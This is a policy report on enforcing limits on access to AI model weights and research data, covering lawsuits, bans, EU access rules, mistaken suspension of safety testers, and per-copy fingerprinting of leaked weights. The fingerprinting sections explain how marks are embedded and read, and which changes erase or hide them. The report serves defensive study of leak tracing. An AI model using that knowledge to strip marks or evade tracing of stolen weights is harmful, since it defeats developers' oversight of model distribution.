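UK Biobank's agreement lets either side ask an English court for an urgent order at any point, although ordinary disputes have to go through discussions that can last 40 business days, followed by mediation. English courts can also order an innocent third party, such as a website, to reveal who uploaded a file. That helps a provider that has found its data online but does not know whom to sue.

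An injunction achieves much less after the weights are published. If 10,000 people have downloaded them, an order against the original leaker leaves 10,000 copies in circulation. To pursue those copies, the developer would have to find the downloaders, most of whom have never signed a use agreement.

### Downloaders who signed nothing

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a US appeals court enforced a licence packaged with software. But Judge Frank Easterbrook noted that the licence would not affect someone who found a copy on the street, although copyright law would still stop the finder from copying the program. People who download leaked weights are in much the same position, except that copyright may not protect the weights.

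Meta tried to close this gap with a licence that treated anyone who used the software as having accepted its terms. This might work against a downloader who received the licence along with the files. The argument would be weak against someone who never saw the licence, since courts generally look for some notice of the terms. The developer therefore has to rely on laws that apply to everyone.

### Is there copyright in weights?

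Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argued in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that model weights mostly do not qualify for copyright. American copyright protects creative choices made by a human author. Weights are billions of numbers that a training algorithm adjusts to improve the model's predictions, and nobody chooses their individual values. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court confirmed that copyright requires a human author. The case concerned a picture whose owner had listed an AI system as its sole author, so it supports Henderson and Lemley's premise but does not settle whether weights qualify.

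Developers can answer that people chose the training data, model design and training settings, much as a photographer chooses the scene and the lens. The comparison is a little generous, because photographers can usually foresee roughly what the picture will look like, while no engineer could predict even one of the weights. The effort and expense of training don't help the developers' case either, because the US Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that hard work alone doesn't earn copyright.

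British law is more favourable to developers because it gives copyright in some computer-generated works to the person who made the arrangements for creating them, though the government consulted in 2024 on abolishing this rule. The best-known European rulings of 2025 considered whether a model's weights contain copies of the works used in training. The English High Court held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model's weights did not, and a Munich court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that a language model's weights could contain memorised song lyrics. Neither court had to decide whether developers own copyright in the weights.

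If copyright doesn't protect model weights, the contract may also be harder to enforce. Meta's licence granted rights only under "Meta's copyright interests", so it may have licensed nothing. US federal law also overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. An appeals court applied this rule in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022) to reject a contract claim by a website whose terms forbade copying its song lyrics. In 2024 a federal judge in California used similar reasoning to rule against X in a case about copying public posts. The court in *ProCD* reached the opposite result, reasoning that a contract binds only its parties. Henderson and Lemley concluded that the enforceability of AI terms was questionable, and found that no model developer had sought money or an injunction for a breach.

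A signed agreement with a university should be easier to enforce than the standard terms attached to widely available models. Promises to keep a model secure, report incidents, admit auditors and delete files create duties that copyright doesn't, so a judge has less reason to find that they merely duplicate copyright. The promise not to pass on copies is the most vulnerable to that finding, unless the agreement also makes clear that the weights are confidential.

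### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law is a better basis for a claim when few people have the weights. In the US, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because it is secret. Confidentiality, security and deletion clauses help to show that the owner took reasonable measures. A company that gave weights to many researchers without any of these clauses would have a weaker case, and Meta's licence had none of them.

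Under trade-secret law, people who acquire a secret they know was stolen may be liable even if they never signed a contract. But the protection lasts only while the information is secret. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court lifted an order against a man who had posted a program for unscrambling DVDs, because so many websites had already carried it that the association probably no longer had a secret to protect. After a similar leak, the leaker would remain liable for destroying the secret, but the developer could lose its claim against anyone who acquired the information later.

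Stealing trade secrets is also a federal crime in the US. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of trade-secret theft and economic espionage for taking files about the company's AI computing systems. The theft offence requires intent to economically benefit someone other than the owner, so it fits a researcher who sells weights to a competitor better than one who posts them for free out of principle.

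### Computer misuse

Hacking laws work best against outsiders and people using borrowed logins. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a policeman searched a police database in return for money. The US Supreme Court held that he had not broken the federal hacking law, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason. An approved researcher who uses a model for a forbidden purpose could raise the same defence.

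A person who logs in as somebody else is in a weaker legal position. The institutions involved in two of the Chinese listings blame people who were not registered on the project and had used a registered researcher's account. The British data regulator's criminal investigators have asked UK Biobank about a possible offence under section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018. That section covers obtaining or disclosing personal data without the consent of the organisation that controls it, and the maximum penalty is a fine.

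### Takedown notices

A takedown notice is quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a copyright owner tells a website that it is hosting an infringing file. If the site removes the file promptly, it avoids liability for its user's infringement. If the user objects, the site restores the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner has gone to court.

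A developer can use a takedown notice to get leaked weights removed from a website before anyone decides whether copyright protects them. The website has little reason to defend a stranger's upload, and the uploader may not want to object, because an objection must include a name and address. But a developer that knowingly makes a false claim can be liable, and if the uploader objects, the developer has to be ready to sue on a copyright that a court may not recognise. Notices also need a host to act on them. BitTorrent users send pieces of the file directly to one another, so removing a web page that links to it doesn't remove their copies.

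Data owners can also get files removed without relying on copyright. UK Biobank hired a Chinese law firm to watch the sale listings and send notices, and asked the British government for help. Alibaba, which owns the website, then removed the listings without a court judgment and set up automatic searches for new ones.

### When disclosure is a crime

Governments protect official statistics more strictly, since few people would answer a census honestly if their answers might get out. Researchers can therefore go to prison for disclosing the confidential records they use. The main US law is the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA).

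| Law | Who can commit the offence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CIPSEA (US), 44 U.S.C. 3572 | Officials and sworn agents, including outside researchers, who wilfully disclose protected information | 5 years in prison, a $250,000 fine, or both |
| Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 (UK), section 39 | Statistics staff and anyone who received the information from them, directly or indirectly | 2 years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both |

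The main obstacle to a contract claim is proving that the disclosure cost someone money, and prosecutors don't have to prove that. The British offence also covers people who received leaked information indirectly, whom a contract would not bind. The American offence applies only to people who have sworn to keep the information confidential, so it would not cover a stranger who downloaded the file.

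The British offence covers only information that identifies a person or organisation, and the American one requires proof that the researcher knew the disclosure was illegal. Neither covers AI weights. A legislature could create a similar offence for the most dangerous models, but it would have to define which models qualify and protect researchers who publish unwelcome findings about them. Otherwise a developer could threaten its critics with prison as well as loss of access.

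### Institutions that are hard to sue

UK Biobank's agreement gives English courts exclusive authority over disputes. UK Biobank could sue a Chinese hospital in London and might win by default if the hospital didn't appear. To collect the money, it would then have to persuade a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. In 2022 the Shanghai Maritime Court recognised an English judgment in a shipping dispute, apparently the first time a Chinese court had done so in a commercial case. No treaty required the court to recognise the judgment, so it relied on reciprocity.

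Under UK Biobank's agreement, disputes go to mediation and then to the English courts. Arbitration, in which the parties appoint a private judge, would give UK Biobank a decision that is easier to enforce abroad, because more than 170 countries, including China, have agreed to enforce arbitration awards under the 1958 New York Convention. A developer that gives model weights to institutions around the world would do better to include an arbitration clause, while keeping the right to ask a court for urgent orders.

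A legal claim would still need evidence, and UK Biobank's committee acknowledged that its account of the Chinese listings relied heavily on what the institutions had told it, which it had little opportunity to check. The people, laptops and internal emails are in China, where an English judge can't order a search.

State universities in the US can also be hard to sue, because states are largely immune from lawsuits in federal court and this immunity usually protects their universities too. In *Allen v. Cooper* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that Congress had not validly removed that immunity for copyright claims. Many state universities also say that state law forbids them to sign an indemnity, so a developer may have to drop that clause or do without some of the country's largest research institutions.

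## Suspension, revocation and bans

A provider can close an institution's account even when it can't sue the institution. It doesn't have to go to court or prove financial loss, and closing an account works as well against a hospital abroad as against a state university. But the people who lose access often didn't break the rules.

### From a warning to closure

Schemes differ in the penalties they write into their terms. Put together, the penalties form a ladder of six steps, which would normally work like this:

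| Step | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast | Who else is hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Software or junior staff | A flagged request or log entry | Minutes to days | Almost nobody |
| Remediation plan | The provider's staff, with the institution | The institution's account of what went wrong | Weeks or months | Colleagues who have to fix the problem |
| Suspension of a project | The provider's staff | Reasonable suspicion | The same day | Everyone on the project |
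| Ban on a person | Senior staff, after hearing the person | A finding that this person broke the terms | Weeks | The person's students and co-authors |
| Ban on an institution | The provider's management | A serious or repeated failure, or a refusal to cooperate | Weeks or months | Every other researcher there |
| Closure of the scheme | The provider's management, sometimes under government pressure | Signs that the scheme itself leaks | Hours or days | Every researcher who uses it |

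A provider suspends a project to prevent possible harm while it finds out what happened, so reasonable suspicion is enough. A ban is a punishment, so the provider should first establish what the person did. A long suspension also punishes a team, but before anyone has found the team at fault. Apollo Research's team is due to spend four months inside OpenAI, so a three-month suspension would take up most of its project.

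Banning an institution is useful when the provider can't tell who broke the terms, for instance because several students shared a login. The threat of a ban also gives the university a reason to train its staff and stop them lending passwords. But a ban harms people who did nothing wrong. Suppose a university has 200 researchers across 40 approved projects. If one researcher breaks the terms and the provider bans the university for a year, the other 199 lose a year's access. A dean who knows this may hesitate to report the next breach. UK Biobank's agreement nevertheless lets it bar an institution indefinitely, and NIH can respond to a breach by ending access to all its controlled genetic data.

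A provider can close a whole scheme without evidence about any individual. OpenAI shut off early access to its video generator, Sora, in 2024 after some testers opened it to the public, and UK Biobank closed its research platform to everyone in April 2026.

Bans can also hurt the provider. OpenAI's embedded programme has four partner organisations, so excluding one would remove a quarter of them. If OpenAI values their work, the partners may doubt that it would exclude anyone over a minor breach. But OpenAI would lose much less by excluding a partner whose findings embarrass it. The threat of exclusion may therefore do more to deter partners from criticising OpenAI than from being careless.

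### What withdrawal can't take back

A provider can revoke hosted access within minutes if it closes every way in. One researcher may have a website login, several API keys and a job still running on the provider's server. Fine-tuned versions of the model usually stay on the provider's machines, so it can lock or delete those too, but it can't take back the answers the researcher has saved.

Regulators who arrange access to social media data have the same difficulty. *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a guide for applicants from the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes two kinds of access. Some researchers will work in a secure environment that doesn't let them take the data out, so withdrawing access ends their use of it. Others will receive files and store them themselves. If the regulator ends their access, they get no new files but still have the old ones until they delete them.

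Revoking access does not stop downloaded weights from running. The developer can still refuse to supply its next model. That matters to researchers who want to study the latest systems, but much less to someone who wanted the model for a crime that the current version can already help with.

A banned researcher may also move to another university and apply again. Identity checks should catch this if the provider keeps a list of the people it has banned. But a ban by one provider doesn't close the researcher's accounts with others.

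### Who has something to lose

The cost of a ban depends on how much the person expected to use the access. Suppose two people each value it at $20,000 a year, with each later year worth about 5% less than the one before. For a researcher with 30 years of work ahead, a permanent ban costs about $307,000 and a five-year ban about $87,000. For a contractor leaving in two months, either ban costs about $3,300. At the 2.5% chance of punishment in the earlier example, the permanent ban has an expected cost of about $7,700 for the researcher and $83 for the contractor.

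These figures are invented, and real people are harder to categorize. A contractor may need a good reference and a doctoral student may want a career in the field, while a professor two years from retirement has little future access to lose. A ban also matters less to a researcher who can do the same work with another company's model. Still, bans alone will probably have little effect on people who are about to leave.

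The developer can partly make up for this by ending each person's access before their contract ends. It can also penalize the employer. A testing firm that expects ten more years of contracts has a lot to lose even if the employee who breaks the terms does not, and it can supervise that employee more closely than the developer can. NIH's rule that a permanent senior employee must sign for each project works in a similar way.

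### Exclusion and fines for misusing health data

AI developers and data providers write most of these penalties into their own contracts, but European lawmakers have begun to put them into legislation. In February 2025 the European Union adopted Regulation 2025/327, which creates the European Health Data Space. Public bodies in each member state will issue permits to researchers who want to use health records, and will check that the researchers follow the permit terms. Researchers will work in secure environments and may publish only anonymous results.

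When one of these bodies finds that a researcher has broken the rules, it must notify the researcher immediately and allow up to four weeks for a response. It can revoke the permit, stop the work and exclude the researcher from all data in the scheme for up to five years. It must also inform its counterparts in other countries through a shared IT system, so that someone excluded in France can't apply unnoticed in Denmark. It is less clear whether the bodies must publish the measures they take against breaches, because Article 57 requires it while Article 63 only allows it.

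The bodies can impose fines as well as these measures, or instead of them:

| Maximum fine | Breaches by data users |
|---|---|
| €10 million or, for a business, 2% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher | Using data outside the permit; not reporting a significant finding about a person's health; not cooperating with the public body |
| €20 million or, for a business, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher | Prohibited uses, such as advertising or decisions about insurance; taking personal data out of the secure environment; trying to identify people; disobeying an enforcement measure |

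A drug company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €40 million. Each country decides whether to fine its public bodies, so public universities may be exempt in some countries.

The regulation forbids researchers to give data to anyone the permit doesn't mention, but that paragraph is not on the list of those that carry a fine. A public body that wanted to fine someone for lending a login would probably have to argue that the person had used the data outside the permit, which names the authorised users.

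When setting a fine, the body must consider whether the breach was deliberate, whether the researcher had broken the rules before, and how the breach came to light, including whether the researcher reported it. This gives institutions a reason to report breaches, which a fixed penalty would not.

Nobody has used these powers, because they apply only from 26 March 2029. The European Commission has until 26 March 2032 to issue guidelines on enforcement, so the national bodies may have to decide cases without them for the first three years. The national bodies will have to report every two years on the fines they impose and the audits they carry out on users. Readers will therefore be able to see whether a country that reports few fines also carried out few audits.

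### Ending access to platform data

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to unpublished data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator first checks that the researchers meet seven conditions, such as belonging to a research organisation, being independent of commercial interests and being able to keep the data secure.

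The penalties under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) are milder than those for health data. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, a law firm's copy of the article, shows that the regulator must end a researcher's access if an investigation finds that the researcher no longer meets the conditions, but must first let the researcher respond. The article doesn't provide for a warning or a temporary suspension. It also sets no fine or exclusion period for researchers, and neither do the detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025).

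The regulator decides whether to end access by judging whether the researcher is still fit to hold the data. Someone who leaves a university for a company loses access without having done anything wrong. Someone who emails a file to a journal's reviewer breaks the rule against sharing data with reviewers, but the regulator can end that person's access only if it concludes that they can't be trusted to keep data secure. The researcher could then apply again, because the law sets no limit on applications.

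Ireland's procedure matters most because most of the largest platforms have their EU base there. Under section 188 of the *Broadcasting Act 2009*, in the Law Reform Commission's updated edition, the regulator must send the researcher written notice with reasons. If the researcher doesn't respond, the decision takes effect after 14 days. The researcher can also ask for a review.

The Commission's detailed rules make it easier to end access cleanly. Every approval has an end date, and platforms must tell the regulator within three working days when access has stopped. Secure environments must give each researcher a unique identity and keep logs for as long as they are needed for an audit. But platforms can't impose deletion rules that might hinder the research unless the regulator has included them in the approval, so a regulator that allows researchers to store files needs to consider deletion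 when it approves access.

Regulators have not yet granted any access that they could withdraw. One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions, as the team recounted in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). In May the Commission met the platforms to help get the first requests started, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Regulators had still approved no applications by 16 September, according to Bruns's notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

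The platform X received the first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million, partly because it had failed to give researchers access to public data, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On* (2026).

The same rules will soon apply to ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI must comply by January 2027 (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 2026). Researchers will then be able to ask a regulator for unpublished data about ChatGPT. OpenAI could complain about a researcher's conduct, but the regulator would decide whether to end the access. OpenAI could also ask the regulator to change a request that threatened its trade secrets, so researchers are unlikely to get the model's weights this way.

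### Suspending the wrong person

AI companies decide whom to cut off from their own programmes, and they can easily mistake safety testers for attackers. In the earlier example, a classifier raised about 1,000 false alarms and 9 true ones in a day. If each alarm came from a different account and the developer suspended them all, 99% of the suspended users would be innocent. Even if reviewers cleared 95% of the false alarms, it would still suspend 50 innocent users along with the 9 guilty ones.

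For *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024), a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen interviewed researchers and read company policies, mostly in March and April 2024. The study covered OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection. They concluded that the companies could suspend or close the accounts of people testing models for dangers when enforcing their terms of service, and that few companies had an adequate appeals process. The study doesn't show how often companies suspended testers by mistake.

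Testers invited by a company run less risk because its staff know who they are. Independent researchers don't have that protection, even though OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection and others promised the White House in July 2023 that they would make it easier for outsiders to find and report weaknesses in their systems.

Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). A safe harbour is a promise not to penalise people for breaking a rule if they meet certain conditions. For AI testers, it would need to protect against both lawsuits and loss of account access, since a company that promises not to sue can still lock a researcher out. When Harrington and Vermeulen did their study, some developers already had safe harbours in their programmes for reporting weaknesses, but they thought these might not be enough to stop legal risks from discouraging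 research. They recommended broader safe harbours and fast-track appeals for researchers.

A company can't offer a safe harbour to everyone who claims to be a researcher, because attackers would claim it too. It could approve researchers in advance, but would then be choosing its own critics. Harrington and Vermeulen warned that developers can favour research that is less commercially threatening. Alternatively, the company could review what a suspended user had done and restore the account if the work was genuine. Independent researchers could then start without permission, but would lose time waiting for the review. For the longer term, Harrington and Vermeulen proposed that policymakers set up an access programme run by an independent intermediary.

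OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for approved security professionals should reduce false alarms about their members' work, but they don't help someone testing whether a model deceives its users.

OpenAI's usual seven-day warning to API customers also works badly for safety testers. Customers are supposed to use that time to stop sending the requests that caused the warning. Safety testers send such requests as part of their job, so they can comply only by giving up the work, and a university that doesn't comply could lose access for all its staff. By contrast, the 14 days' notice in Irish law gives researchers a chance to argue that they did nothing wrong.

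OpenAI and Anthropic both let customers appeal against some decisions, but each company hears the appeals against its own decisions. A researcher who has criticised the company might reasonably want someone else to hear the appeal.

The people whom bans deter best are probably also the ones who most fear being suspended by mistake. In the earlier example, a permanent ban cost a researcher with a long career ahead about $307,000, whether or not the researcher deserved it. Even a 1% risk of a mistaken ban would have an expected cost of about $3,100, which may be enough to make a cautious researcher drop a test that looks too much like an attack.

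Slow appeals also help little when testing periods are short. The outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, so a 14-day appeal would have outlasted the test. For an appeal to help, the developer would have to decide it within a day or two, or extend the testing period by the time lost.

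## Fingerprinting each copy of a model's weights

A developer can suspend, ban or sue a recipient only if it can identify them. Logs help with this for hosted access, but to trace a leaked copy of the weights, the developer has to make each copy slightly different before sending it out and record who received it.

A fingerprint is a secret pattern that identifies one recipient's copy of a model. A watermark is a pattern that all copies share, so it shows whose model has leaked but not who leaked it. Researchers use the two words loosely. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) uses "watermark" for a mark that is different for each recipient. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) uses "fingerprint" for traits that a model has without anyone adding them. Such traits can show that one model descends from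 another, but they can't identify a recipient because identical copies share them.

Tracing is easiest when one recipient acts alone, with no other copies to compare or merge.

### Three places for a mark

The simplest marks are attached to the file. The developer can give each recipient a personal download link, write an identifier into the file as Google does with AlphaFold 3, or record the hash of each recipient's version. An investigator who finds the file can then compare it with the delivery records. These marks cost almost nothing and don't change the model's answers, but removing them doesn't harm the model either. Saving the weights in another format can drop the identifier, and changing one number out of billions changes the hash. *ZK-Trace* (Karim, Raichur and colleagues, 2026), which aims to trace leaks of a model that detects interference with satellite navigation, uses fingerprints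 to identify copies whose hash no longer matches. File marks therefore mostly catch people who pass on the files unchanged.

A mark in the weights themselves is harder to lose. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion weights. A developer could secretly choose 64 of them and raise or lower each slightly, in a different random pattern for each recipient. To read the mark, the developer would subtract the original weights from the leaked ones at those 64 places. The chance that an innocent recipient's pattern matched all 64 would be about 1 in 18 quintillion. But further training shifts the weights, so practical methods spread the mark more widely and accept an imperfect match.

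Sometimes the investigator can't get the weights, for instance when a website offers a chatbot that may be running a stolen model. The developer can prepare for this by training each copy to give a particular answer to a secret prompt. The investigator then only has to send the prompt and read the reply.

| Place of the mark | What the investigator needs | How the investigator reads it | Main weakness |
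|---|---|---|---|
| File or download link | The leaked file, unaltered | Compares its identifier or hash with the delivery records | Re-saving the weights can remove it |
| The weights | The leaked weights, even if altered, and usually the originals | Looks for each recipient's pattern | Useless if nobody can get hold of the leaked weights |
| The model's behaviour | The ability to send prompts | Sends secret prompts and counts the expected answers | The operator controls what goes into the model and what comes out |

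### Secret prompts with unlikely answers

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) worked out a method of the third kind in detail in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*. They train a model on pairs of a prompt (the key) and the answer the model should give to it (the response).

The operator of a stolen model may want to detect the keys and refuse to answer them. Some earlier methods used strings of unrelated words as keys, which are easy to filter out. Nasery and colleagues instead ask a language model to write an ordinary sentence that starts with one of the 10,000 most common English words. Each key is 16 tokens long and looks like something a customer might type.

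The response is harder to choose. If it is the word that most models would say next, a match proves nothing. If it is a random word, the model has to learn something it considers wildly improbable, and this damages it. Nasery and colleagues therefore take a word from just outside the likely ones, a method they call Perinucleus sampling, after the part of a cell that surrounds the nucleus. Here is an invented example for the key "For breakfast she had tea and":

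| Next word | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| toast | 45% | 45% |
| biscuits | 20% | 65% |
| eggs | 16% | 81% |
| cake | 5% | 86% |
| porridge | 4% | 90% |
| fruit | 3% | 93% |

The nucleus consists of the most likely words, counted from the top until their total probability reaches a threshold. The developer then picks at random from the next few words, and the number of words it picks from is called the width. The example uses the same settings as the main experiments, a threshold of 80% and a width of three, so the nucleus ends at "eggs" and the choice is between "cake", "porridge" and "fruit". If the developer picks "porridge", it trains the copy to put "porridge" first. A customer who happened to type the key would see a slightly unusual but sensible answer. In the main experiments, the unmarked model gave the chosen responses an average probability of 1.4%.

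Training a copy on the pairs could still make it worse at other tasks, so the method includes two safeguards. After each training step, the developer moves the weights three quarters of the way back towards their original values. The developer also adds text generated by the original model to the training data, to preserve the copy's normal behaviour.

With 1,024 pairs and both safeguards, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 61.1 on six standard tests, compared with 55.8 when the responses were random words. Nasery and colleagues then raised the number of pairs to 24,576 without a significant drop in the score, whereas earlier methods had inserted at most about 100. On Gemma and Mistral models, the relative loss was about 5%.

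They next trained the marked copies further on Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000 instructions with example answers. A copy that started with 1,024 pairs still gave 77% of the responses afterwards, and one that started with 8,192 gave more than 60%, or roughly 5,000. As the developer adds pairs, the share that survive falls but the number rises. Without the safeguards, more of the 1,024 pairs survived (97%), but the average test score was 58.0.

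To trace leaks, the developer trains different key-response pairs into each copy and tries every recipient's keys on the suspect model. With 1,000 recipients and 100 keys each, this takes 100,000 short prompts. The suspect model's operator can record them all, and Nasery and colleagues assume that, in the worst case, a key becomes public once someone has used it. A copy with 1,024 pairs could then be tested only about ten times with 100 keys each time, which is one reason to want thousands of pairs per copy.

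### The chance of naming the wrong recipient

An unmarked model will give some of the responses by luck. Nasery and colleagues proved an upper limit on how often luck alone produces a match:

Chance of a false match ≤ exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²)

M is the number of keys tested, m is the number of correct responses the investigator requires, and k is the width, the number of words from which the developer drew each response. With a width of three, a model that has never seen the pairs can guess at most one response in three correctly on average, even if it always answers with one of the three candidates. Across M keys, it should therefore average no more than M/k correct responses. The rest of the formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a total of independent chance events is likely to stray from its average.

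Suppose the investigator tests 100 keys and requires 60 correct responses:

- Luck should produce at most 100/3, or 33.3.
- The pass mark is 26.7 above that, and 26.7 squared is about 711.
- Multiplying by 2/100 gives 14.2.
- exp(−14.2) is about 0.0000007, or 7 in 10 million.

The true risk is lower. A model that guesses right one time in three has about a 4 in 100 million chance of guessing right 60 or more times, and real models guess right much less often. When Nasery and colleagues tried 1,024 keys on publicly available unmarked models, most models gave most of the chosen responses a probability below 10%.

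The bound assumes that the developer drew each response independently and at random and kept the pairs secret, and that the investigator fixed the pass mark before seeing the results. It fails if two recipients' copies share keys, because the other recipient's copy would then give some of the leaked copy's responses, or if someone has trained the pairs into an unrelated model.

The figure of 7 in 10 million applies to a single recipient, but an investigator often starts with a long list. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (Fei, Dai and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate tests with separate error rates, one for checking a claim about a named recipient and one for finding the culprit among many. Each extra recipient is another chance of a false match, so the limit on the overall chance rises to about 1 in 15,000 with 100 recipients, 1 in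 1,500 with 1,000, and 1 in 150 with 10,000.

One remedy is to set an acceptable risk of false accusation in advance and divide it among the recipients. Karim and colleagues allow a risk of 1 in 1,000 for each investigation. A pass mark of 60 would stay within that limit for 1,000 recipients but not for 10,000. A mark of 62 would be enough for 10,000, so a much longer list requires only a slightly higher mark.

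Further training that erases keys is a bigger problem. If only 60% of a leaked copy's keys still work, it will give about 60 correct responses out of 100, and a pass mark of 62 would miss it more often than not. Lowering the mark to 50 would raise the false-match limit to about 4 in 1,000 for each recipient. Testing more keys is better. With 400 keys and a pass mark of 200, the limit is about 2 in 10 billion, and the leaked copy should give about 240 correct responses, well above the pass mark.

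Even a perfect match identifies only the leaked copy, not who leaked it. Karim and colleagues point out that their scheme can't show whether the recipient or the server that issued the copy leaked it.

### Marks in the weights

Training a separate set of pairs into every copy takes computing time. In *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025), Guo, Zhu and colleagues at Lenovo avoid this by calculating the changes to the weights directly. They want to protect models that run on customers' own devices.

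Guo and colleagues' method changes the model's embedding layer, a table with one row of numbers for each token the model knows. For each user, the developer picks 50 secret rows and a secret way of shuffling the numbers in each. The developer then adjusts a few numbers in each row so that a particular calculation on the shuffled row comes out close to zero. The calculation also uses products of weights from elsewhere in the model. Guo and colleagues chose products that stay the same when someone rearranges or rescales the weights without changing the model's answers, so the mark should survive attempts to disguise a copy this way. The developer also adds random noise to the other rows to hide the marked ones.

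To read the mark, the investigator repeats the calculation on the leaked weights for each of the 50 rows, once with the user's secret shuffle and many times with random ones. A row counts as a match if the user's result is among the 20% closest to zero. A wrong user's shuffle would match about 10 rows by luck, and the investigator requires 30 to identify a user. With 100,000 users on the list, the chance that any wrong user reaches 30 is about 7 in 100,000. Both this figure and Nasery and colleagues' bound depend on the assumption that the matches are independent.

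The changes hardly affected the model's test scores. Llama3-8B averaged 65.6 on ten standard tests before marking and between 65.6 and 66.1 with the marks for multiple users.

Another way to fingerprint a copy is to reorder its weights. Many of a model's internal units can swap places, along with their connections, without changing the model's answers. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis, tests this on Meta's Llama models by turning a user's ID into a list of numbers, each of which selects the order of the units in one part of the model. But Guo and colleagues warn that an identity stored this way is easy to erase.

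Liu and colleagues designed marks that an investigator can read either from the weights or by sending prompts. Their method is for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Each recipient gets a code with 16 positions and four possible values at each, which allows about 4.3 billion codes. The developer trains only once, producing 64 small sets of weight changes, one for each combination of position and value. To make a recipient's copy, the developer adds the 16 sets that match the recipient's code to the original weights. When a prompt begins with the secret phrase for one position, the changes steer the router towards a particular expert, which reveals the value at that position.

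An investigator who has the weights can observe which experts the router picks, or subtract the original weights and work out which sets the developer added. Liu and colleagues correctly identified every copy this way, with up to 10,000 recipients. Without the weights, the investigator builds candidate copies and checks which one best explains the suspect model's answers. Using only text answers to 128 prompts per suspect model, this method recovered 234 of 240 codes in full.

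Sending 128 prompts is much more discreet than sending 100,000, but the prompts are conspicuous because the secret phrases are made of rare punctuation or invented words. An operator could screen these out more easily than ordinary sentences. Such screening wouldn't matter to an investigator who has the weights and can run the model without the operator.

The marks also lowered accuracy somewhat. On four kinds of task, the marked copies kept 96.9% of the original models' accuracy on average, but one model, Moonlight-16B, fell from 55.8% to 49.9% on a programming test. A researcher who tested a marked copy might therefore underestimate what the original can do.

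### What ordinary changes do to a mark

An honest researcher may weaken a mark by fine-tuning, quantising or pruning the model. Fine-tuning is often the purpose of the project. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a cheaper computer, and pruning removes weights or whole parts of the model that seem to matter little. A missing mark is therefore poor evidence that someone tried to remove it.

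Other teams have found Nasery and colleagues' method less durable than its inventors reported. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, put 1,024 pairs into three small models and could no longer detect the mark after fine-tuning on any of four datasets, including Alpaca, on which Nasery and colleagues had reported 77% survival. Gloaguen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, also found that the mark did not withstand fine-tuning or quantisation.

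Both teams were presenting rival methods, which did better in their own tests. Sun and colleagues also inserted every mark with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small add-on to the weights, and this may have made the pairs easier to forget. But the inventors were promoting a method too, and it outlasted the two older designs they compared it with. A developer should probably expect survival somewhere between the two results, and test the method on its own model before relying on it.

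The rival methods spread the mark over many ordinary answers. Sun and colleagues train a model to phrase the conclusions of its maths answers using secret sentence structures, and an investigator counts how often these appear in 100 replies. They detected this mark after every change they tried, but it proves only who owns the model, not which copy leaked. To trace a leak, the developer would have to train a different set of structures into each copy and show that an investigator can tell the sets apart.

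*Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) compared six ways of putting secret behaviour into Qwen3.5-9B, a Chinese model. The table gives its best result next to the others. Sun and colleagues recorded only whether they detected the mark, while most of the other figures measure how much of it was still readable.

| Test | After fine-tuning | After quantisation to 4 bits | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
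| Sun and colleagues, on Nasery and colleagues' method | Not detected after any of 4 datasets | Detected in 1 of 3 models | Detected in 5 of 6 tests at 20%, none of 6 at 50% |
| *Construction-Driven Injection*, best of six methods | 88% and 94% | 95% | 68% at 30%, 17% at 40% |
| Liu and colleagues, using prompts only | 100% | At least 84% | At least 71% with half the experts removed |
| Liu and colleagues, using the weights | At least 98% | 100% | 100% with half the experts removed |
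| Guo and colleagues, using the weights | Over 99.9% for Llama3-8B (calculated) | 84% to 100% | Nearly 100% at 10% |

Marks generally survived better when the investigator had the weights. Removing the expert that a secret phrase should activate hides the mark from someone who sees only the model's behaviour, but the changes that steered the router remain in the weights.

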